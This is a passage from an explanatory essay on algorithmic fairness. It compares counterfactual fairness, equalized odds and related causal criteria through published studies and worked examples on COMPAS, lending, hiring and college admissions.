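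Passing the test is evidence that group membership doesn't affect the prediction, as long as nothing has cancelled the effect. Anthis and Veitch prove that a counterfactually fair predictor passes, but their proof of the converse assumes faithfulness, which rules out such cancellation. That assumption is reasonable for a predictor that nobody has adjusted to equalize error rates, but much less so after Hardt and colleagues' repair. The hospital could restore equalized odds by flagging a random half of the unflagged people in group 0, which would raise that group's rates to 90% and 60% too. Yet someone from the postcode who lacks the marker would certainly be flagged, but would have had only a 50% chance of being flagged in group 0.

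Anthis and Veitch propose enforcing counterfactual fairness with existing tools for enforcing statistical criteria, but those tools can produce the cancellation that their theorem assumes doesn't occur. An auditor learns more from equalized odds if the developer didn't train the model to satisfy it.

The auditor also has to know which diagram is right. If the difference in illness between the groups came from misdiagnosis instead of selection, the matching criterion would be demographic parity, and the original predictor would fail it by 20 points. Silva mentions Anthis and Veitch's paper as one that readers should check for gaps and supplement with explicit assumptions where necessary.

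### The experiment

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on a standard data set about the incomes of American adults. They invented a protected attribute, assigned it to half of the people, and let it affect one feature by changing most of those people's recorded race to "Other". They then introduced each kind of bias in turn. To build a counterfactually fair predictor, they trained an ordinary one on all the features and the attribute, calculated its prediction for each person with A = 0 and with A = 1, and averaged the two according to the groups' shares of the population. This works only if the association is purely spurious. The gaps between groups, in percentage points, were:

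| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | less than 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, the gap nearly vanished for the criterion predicted by the theory and remained for the other two. The experiment started with fair predictors and measured their gaps, so it supports the inference from counterfactual fairness to the statistical criterion. It did not test the reverse inference, which an auditor needs.

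Anthis and Veitch's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that fairness must reduce accuracy. With measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% versus 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% versus 80.3%). This advantage was smaller with selection on the label and absent with selection on the predictors. These results all depend on using an attribute that had no effect on income, which they could guarantee only because they had invented the attribute.

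### Splitting a gap in error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim combine the two criteria without claiming that they are equivalent. They use a causal model to explain where a gap in error rates comes from. They begin with a case in which race, earlier convictions and a third trait always coincide. Three predictors, each using a different one of the three, all have a gap of 100 percentage points in false positive rates, even though each treats people differently for a different reason.

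To separate the reasons, take white defendants who did not reoffend and compare them with black defendants who did not. The gap has three parts:

- The direct part is the change in the white defendants' predictions if the predictor had their race as black and everything else stayed the same.
- The indirect part comes from features that race affects, such as earlier convictions. It compares the white defendants' own convictions with those they would have had as black defendants who did not reoffend.
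- The spurious part comes from traits that are associated with race but not caused by it, such as age.

The three effects add up to the whole gap if all are measured in the same direction, and they can offset one another. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the false positive rate was 47.6 points lower in group 1 than in group 0, although the direct effect of belonging to group 1 raised it by 38.1 points. A predictor trained to halve the total gap had a larger direct effect, 62.0 points. Another predictor, trained with a limit on each effect, had the same total gap but a direct effect of 19.1 points. Its accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.4% for the other two predictors.

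A court that looked only at error rates would have counted the second predictor as an improvement. To see the problem, it would need the causal diagram and records of enough common causes to estimate the three parts, and even these may be insufficient. Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate the direct part for predictors of reoffending that used earlier convictions, because race may affect convictions and convictions may affect reoffending. They had to drop convictions from the predictor. After they also removed the direct effect of race, its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained predictor that used convictions. Most lenders would have the same problem with income.

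### Which influences are a business necessity

American law sometimes allows an employer or lender to use a characteristic associated with a protected attribute if the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, build a range of criteria on this idea of business necessity. Someone first decides which routes of influence are necessary. The attribute's effect on the prediction must then equal its effect on the true outcome along each necessary route and be zero along every other route. A lender allowed to consider income could thus let group membership lower its predictions of repayment through income only as much as it lowers actual repayment through income.

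If no route is necessary, the result is demographic parity. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that if all routes are necessary, the result is predictive parity, and other choices fall in between. But matching average effects doesn't guarantee predictive parity. If a predictor reproduced the average effect of group membership but was otherwise random, people with the same prediction would have different expected outcomes depending on their group.

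Equalized odds falls outside this range. In the earlier credit rating example, the share of the gap it corrected depended on how accurate the ratings were, not on which influences anyone considered acceptable.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to COMPAS. They imagined a court that allows differences due to age and sex, but not direct effects of race or effects through earlier offences and the current charge. These are the contributions to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points:

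| Route | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through offences and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the first two routes, where the court requires zero. It passes on the third, because 3.8 is statistically indistinguishable from 3.2. The adjusted predictor passes on all three. The direct effect in COMPAS would be a problem even for a court that considered every route necessary, since race had almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending. The court's choice matters much more for the route through offences.

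Applying the method requires knowing which variables race affects and which are only associated with it, and assuming that no hidden factor distorts the estimates. The effects can then be calculated from ordinary records. The recorded outcome must also be trustworthy. If police bias inflates recorded reoffending in one group, a predictor that matches the recorded effect along a necessary route will reproduce the bias.

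### The same person with the same outcome

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, apply the idea behind equalized odds to individuals. They compare a patient with the counterfactual version of that patient, but require equal predictions only if both versions have the same outcome. They call this individual equalized counterfactual odds and write it as

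P(Ŷ(a, U) | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a).

Here Y(a′) is the outcome the patient would have had with the attribute a′. (Counterfactual equalized odds, despite the similar name, changes the treatment decision and not the attribute.)

Pfohl and colleagues add the extra condition because underestimating a patient's risk may leave a disease untreated, while overestimating it may lead to needless treatment with side effects. Suppose a woman won't have a heart attack but would have one if she were a man. Ordinary counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction for both versions of her, which would be wrong for one of them. Pfohl and colleagues' criterion allows the predictions to differ.

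The same condition makes the criterion less demanding in the electricians example. The 20 talented people whom the colleges turned away would have been qualified in group 0, so the criterion doesn't require the employer to treat their actual and counterfactual versions alike. Hiring only the qualified therefore satisfies it. Hiring all the talented also satisfies it, because that policy is counterfactually fair, so the criterion doesn't settle the dispute between the two policies.

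It also requires more causal knowledge than the other combinations. The hospital needs equations for how the attribute affects a patient's features and outcome, and it has to apply them to individual patients. Pfohl and colleagues tried this with hospital records to predict deaths and long stays. They assumed a causal diagram and trained a neural network to generate a counterfactual version of each patient, including an outcome. When training the predictor, they penalised differences between its predictions for a patient and for the counterfactual version only if both had the same outcome. This let them trade some accuracy for fairness among the patients the network had generated. They don't guarantee that the network recovered the true causal effects, and they note that one generally can't tell from records alone how far a predictor meets the criterion.

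## Objections to counterfactual criteria

Counterfactual fairness assumes that a person's race or sex could have been different while they remained the same person. Some critics doubt that this makes sense. Others accept the assumption but doubt that anyone can determine what would have happened to that person, or think that a predictor can meet the criterion and still do harm.

### Is sex a separate cause?

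The usual causal diagram of the Berkeley admissions has arrows from sex to choice of department and from both to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such a diagram rests on a mistake about what sex is:

1. A causal diagram treats each arrow as a separate mechanism that someone could change without altering the others. This assumption is called modularity.
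2. The diagram therefore treats sex as a trait that exists apart from its effects and would mean the same without them.
3. But sex as a social status partly consists of these supposed effects, such as the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics.
4. Changing part of what makes a status what it is changes the status itself.
5. So the diagram can't show what would happen if one of these patterns changed and sex otherwise stayed as it is.

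The third step is the contentious one, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support it with a comparison to religion. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being a Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing Catholicism, but if all Catholics went to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be a different religion. A modular diagram, however, implies that everything else about it would stay the same.

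To show that sex is similar, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not wrong in the way that rejecting women is, because sex affects how people are treated in many parts of life. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a similar injustice.

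The earlobe example explains well why sex discrimination is especially serious, but it doesn't show that the social patterns are parts of sex, because they could be just as serious if they were effects of sex. The argument is also stronger against path-specific fairness than against ordinary counterfactual fairness. A path-specific test may require a world where women choose departments as men do but sex otherwise works as it does now. The ordinary test changes one applicant in an otherwise unchanged society, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine changing a single person's features.

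Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related doubt about race. They describe three views: race is a biological trait; races do not exist, so there is nothing to change; or races are products of history and power, and the concept is worth keeping to fight injustice. They think race in the third sense arguably can't be varied apart from that purpose. Only the biological view would then fit a counterfactual test, and they consider that view scientifically outdated.

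Their treatment of the third view is hard to accept. Money is also a social creation, yet we can sensibly ask what someone would have done with more of it. They also describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and keeping everything else about them the same, but that is the attribute swap. Their practical advice is compatible with counterfactual fairness. They want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted and what harm their choice might do.

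### A shorthand for many changes

Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard a change of race as a "notational shortcut" for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. For the lender's applicant, these might include changes in where her parents could rent a home, which school accepted her and what employers offered to pay her, all of which could have been different for the same person. This is a good answer to the objection that the criterion needs a biological view of race, but someone still has to decide which changes to include.

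A narrower approach changes only what the decision maker believes about a person's race, for example by changing the name on a job application or masking the person's appearance, two methods that Nilforoshan and colleagues mention. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't all perceive race the same way. A researcher can still measure how an employer responds to a name, although audits of language models found that the result can depend on which cue is used. The greater limitation is that changing a name on the day of the application doesn't change the applicant's upbringing, so perceived race can give meaning to the attribute swap but not to all of counterfactual fairness.

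The result also depends on when the applicant's perceived group is imagined to change. Suppose a college requires 70 marks and an applicant from group 1 has 60. If the examiners had taken her for a member of group 0, she would have had 63. If her secondary school had done so as well, she would have had 68, and if everyone had done so since her birth, 74. She would have been admitted only in the last case. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly argue that whether an applicant called Nora would have been admitted if she were not Latina depends on which imagined versions of her count as similar enough to the real one.

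According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, specifying when and how the attribute changes is advisable because it makes it possible to attribute unfairness to the people responsible. In the example, the examiners account for 3 of the missing marks and the school for another 5. Even if the college knows this, it still has to decide whether it should make up for what the examiners and the school did.

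Equalized odds avoids most of these difficulties because it requires only a record of each person's group and outcome. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that statistical criteria also depend on an account of what a group is. Without one, it is hard to explain why unequal error rates between men and women matter more than unequal error rates between people with different earlobes.

### One set of records, several answers

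Suppose the question makes sense and an employer wants to answer it. The employer interviews everyone who holds a certain certificate, which 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 do. Assume for now that group membership shares no causes with the certificate. Here are two causal models of the same 100 people, sorted by when they would hold the certificate:

| Would hold the certificate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
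|---|---|---|
| In either group | 40 | 10 |
| Only in group 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Only in group 1 | 0 | 30 |
| In neither group | 30 | 0 |

Both models give an interview rate of 70% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, but they differ on how an applicant from group 1 whom the employer turned down would have fared in group 0. In model 1, 30 of the 60 people like her would have held the certificate, so her chance of an interview would have been 50%. In model 2, it would have been 100%. As with the car insurer's equations, even a perfect experiment couldn't show which model is correct.

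Other models give chances between 50% and 100%, but the records rule out anything lower, because at least 30 of the 60 must account for the gap between the groups. The employer can therefore conclude that its rule is not counterfactually fair, even without knowing which model is true. If half of each group held the certificate, the records could not show whether the rule was counterfactually fair, as with the college that accepted half of each group.

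This conclusion assumes that group and access to the certificate have no shared causes. If birthplace affected both, it could account for some of the gap. Such a hidden cause is called an unmeasured confounder, and *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus et al., 2020) examines the problem. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. If birthplace accounted for 10 of the 30 points, at least 20 of the 60 refused applicants would still have held the certificate in group 0. The rule could be fair only if birthplace accounted for all 30 points.

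### Bounds for COMPAS

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) calculate such ranges for more complicated cases in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Their method starts from a causal diagram that may include hidden causes, and it doesn't assume that effects are linear. It samples many sets of equations that fit both the diagram and the data, and reports the range containing 95% of the answers. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true values.

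They applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data, where they counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high. These are their ranges for how much a different age or sex would change a defendant's chance of a high score:

| Change | Current charge | Earlier offences | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanour | More than two | +2.9 to +36.7 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | Felony | More than two | +1.2 to +25.4 |
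| From female to male | Misdemeanour | Two or fewer | +7.9 to +47.4 |
| From female to male | Felony | Two or fewer | −6.3 to +31.0 |
| From female to male | Misdemeanour | More than two | −35.6 to +6.6 |
| From female to male | Felony | More than two | −40.8 to −2.0 |

Four of the six ranges exclude zero, which is evidence of an effect, but the effect could be trivial or very large. The other two include zero, so they don't establish its direction.

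In Rho and colleagues' analysis, race had exactly zero effect on the COMPAS score. They had a program infer the causal diagram from the data and then adjusted it using background knowledge, which left no route by which race could affect the score. COMPAS was therefore counterfactually fair with respect to race by construction, and the whole gap of about 25 points between black defendants and others was attributed to hidden shared causes. Plečko and Bareinboim used a different diagram and found both direct and indirect effects of race. Bounds allow for uncertainty about the equations, but they don't correct for a wrong diagram. It is hard to believe that race has no effect on anyone's criminal record, and Rho and colleagues themselves argue that the gap should still count as unfair.

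### Two credit officers

Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, measures how much a disagreement over one arrow can matter. He trained two models, which stand for credit officers, on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants. In one model gender directly affects credit risk, and in the other it does not. Each model then assessed the same 300 applicants and approved those whose predicted chance of being a good risk was at least 70%:

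| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| True positive rate, women minus men | −56.7 points | −13.4 points |
| Approval rate if all applicants were women, minus the rate if all were men | −15.0 points | +3.7 points |

The models disagreed about 65 applicants (21.7%). Neither was clearly preferable on accuracy, since the areas under their ROC curves were 0.563 and 0.555, where guessing gives 0.5. More accurate models might disagree less. The last row is also an average over the applicants, so it doesn't test counterfactual fairness for any one of them.

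Álvarez treats the models as competing worldviews and doesn't try to merge them. This could help a bank understand why its officers disagree. But if two models imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same applicant, they can't both be right. An auditor can compare the true positive rates with the recorded credit risks without deciding between the models. This objection therefore doesn't apply to equalized odds, although that criterion has its own problems when outcomes are missing or wrong.

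Kusner and colleagues respond to competing causal models by making a predictor approximately fair under all of them at once. They also point out that counterfactuals are harder to give up than they seem. A lender might check only that group membership has no average effect on its decisions, then claim that this average doesn't hide opposite effects on different people. They call that second claim "just a counterfactual claim in disguise". Loftus and colleagues warn that ideas of fairness can also mislead when they conflict with the real causes.

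### Policies that every decision maker would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of imposing these criteria. They imagine a college with a limited number of places, whose staff want students who will graduate and also want more students from a disadvantaged group. The value of admitting an applicant is

u = r + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to that group, otherwise 0),

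where r is the chance of graduating if admitted. The number λ, which is zero or more, is the weight a member of staff gives to diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another one that everybody prefers, whatever their λ.

For example, suppose a college uses a lottery to fill 150 places from 300 applicants. In group 0, 100 applicants have an 80% chance of graduating and 100 have a 40% chance. In group 1, 40 have an 80% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The lottery would admit about 50 people from group 1 and produce about 88 graduates. If the college instead admitted the 60 strongest applicants from group 1 and 90 of the group 0 applicants with an 80% chance, it would have about 10 more students from group 1 and about 112 graduates.

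Nilforoshan and colleagues prove three results:

| Criterion | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness | Every policy that satisfies the criterion is strongly dominated, for almost every distribution of applicants | Staff agree on who is worth admitting and on the ranking within each group; the values of u are spread continuously |
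| Counterfactual predictive parity | Every such policy is strongly dominated in some common cases | Two groups; r follows a beta distribution in each, with a lower average in the disadvantaged group |
| Counterfactual fairness, and path-specific fairness given all recorded features | The chance of admission can depend only on features that the attribute doesn't affect | Finitely many combinations of features; a change of attribute could give a person any other combination, apart from the features it doesn't affect |

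Conditional principal fairness applies principal fairness within each group of people who share certain features. For this criterion and the path-specific one, the first theorem also assumes that those features take finitely many values. "Almost every" means exceptions exist but would require a coincidence.

The first result is easiest to explain for counterfactual equalized odds. An efficient college sets a threshold for each group and admits everyone above it. The thresholds must fill the available places and give equal admission rates among people who would graduate. With two groups, these requirements determine both thresholds. The criterion also requires equal admission rates among people who would not graduate, which these thresholds normally don't produce. To satisfy the criterion, the college has to turn away some applicants and admit less promising ones from the same group. The argument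 doesn't depend on counterfactuals, and Nilforoshan and colleagues extend it to ordinary equalized odds.

The third result can force the college to hold a lottery. Suppose the college records only race and test score, and the applicant most likely to be admitted has an 80% chance. With a different race she might have had any score, and her average chance over those scores must also be 80%. Since nobody has a higher chance, everyone of the other race must have exactly 80%. By the same reasoning, the rest of her own group must have 80% too. If the college also recorded age, and race didn't affect age, the college could choose by age but still not by test score.

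An exception arises when race changes everyone's score by the same amount. The college can then use thresholds that differ by that amount, much as the car insurer subtracted the effect of group from the redness of a car. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. Basing admission on applicants' true background factors would also be fair, but a college that estimates those factors from race and test score is still using only race and test score. This makes the problem of knowledge worse, because the college can't use the scores at all without the kind of exact equation that no data can confirm.

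A simulation of 100,000 applicants illustrates the theorems. One group had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average preparation and test scores. With λ set to ¼, the best policy under each criterion produced fewer graduates and fewer students from the disadvantaged group than some other policy would have. The best policy was a lottery under counterfactual fairness, and also under a path-specific version that ruled out only the effect of educational opportunity on test scores other than through preparation.

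A defender of counterfactual criteria can reply that the college's goals omit the claim that talented people may have to a place, even if poor schooling has made them less likely to graduate. The first theorem assumes that everyone ranks the applicants within a group in the same way, which in the example means by their chance of graduating. Someone who accepts the claim of talent would rank them differently. The theorems also concern exact equality, so a college that tolerated small gaps might find an efficient policy that almost satisfies a criterion.

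The first reply has limits. People who defend these criteria usually hope to help disadvantaged groups, and it would be strange for them to insist on a policy that admits fewer members of those groups and produces fewer graduates. But Nilforoshan and colleagues' alternative, choosing the policy with the best expected results, is also difficult because the college has to estimate the effects of its decisions and agree on how much diversity is worth.

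### Influences that are not unjust

Counterfactual fairness forbids some influences that seem harmless, as the examples of the visually impaired driver and the Spanish test showed. Beigang explains what goes wrong in such cases with three conditions for wrongful discrimination:

1. Someone treats a person less favourably than another real or imagined person.
2. A difference in a protected attribute helps to explain this treatment.
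3. The treatment fails to respect the person's equal worth, or fails to treat them as an individual.

Counterfactual fairness tests only for the first two. Beigang gives the example of a landlord who assumes from an applicant's religion that they won't pay the rent, and ignores their secure job and good references. The landlord gives too much weight to the group and too little to what the person has done. Refusing a driving licence to someone who can't see the road does not involve this mistake.

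This is the reasoning behind causal relevance fairness, which compares the attribute's effects on the prediction and on the outcome. The effect on the outcome is

α(Y) = P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) − P(Y(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a),

and Beigang defines α(Ŷ) in the same way for the prediction. The requirement that α(Ŷ) ≤ α(Y) needs care with signs. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers the chance of repaying by 10 points but lowers the chance of a positive prediction by 30. Then α(Y) is −0.10 and α(Ŷ) is −0.30, which satisfies the inequality for group 1 even though the prediction exaggerates the effect threefold. Comparing the sizes of the effects and requiring them to have the same direction would fix this. It would also preserve Beigang's view that a predictor may ignore a relevant attribute, as in affirmative action.

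Causal relevance fairness doesn't distinguish an impairment from an injustice, as the case of the electricians showed. It also requires more causal knowledge than counterfactual fairness does, because someone has to estimate how the attribute affects the outcome as well as the prediction.

In the licence example, a perfect forecast of accidents would satisfy equalized odds. An imperfect driving test would probably violate it, because people with the impairment have more accidents on average (see the discussion of base rates). Equalized odds can therefore also rule out a reasonable test.

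### Disadvantages outside the list

Counterfactual fairness also ignores disadvantages that no protected attribute caused, such as attending a college that didn't offer the course the law school favoured. Equalized odds for race wouldn't help students from that college either, because their racial mix is the same as that of the students who had the course.

One could extend the list to every circumstance people don't choose. This would bring the criterion close to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. But the two can still conflict. Suppose a bank insures business loans by predicting the quality of each owner's next decisions. Frank has often been reckless but is about to behave sensibly. Rita has always been careful but is about to make one foolish decision. The bank predicts both correctly and insures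 only Frank. A meteorite then destroys his business, Rita's mistake ruins hers, and both default.

The bank relied only on decisions for which Frank and Rita are responsible, so it satisfied even the extended criterion. Yet Rita ends up worse off than Frank despite making better choices all her life, which many luck egalitarians would call unfair. The example is far-fetched, and that verdict depends on judging people by their whole record instead of by the decision that led to the loss. An insurer might reasonably consider only the next decision.

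The extended list can also forbid decisions that leave nobody worse off than anyone else. Suppose a hospital has two doses of a drug for two patients, Alice and Bob, and distributes them to do the most good. It gives each patient one dose, which restores both to the same level of health. If Bob's body had responded differently, he would have got both doses. Since he didn't choose how his body responds, the hospital's method is not counterfactually fair, even though neither patient has less than the other.

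In a later thesis, Beigang distinguishes fair prediction from fair allocation of goods. On this view, a law school could predict students' results fairly and still owe something to those whose college never offered the course, but neither counterfactual fairness nor equalized odds would determine how much.
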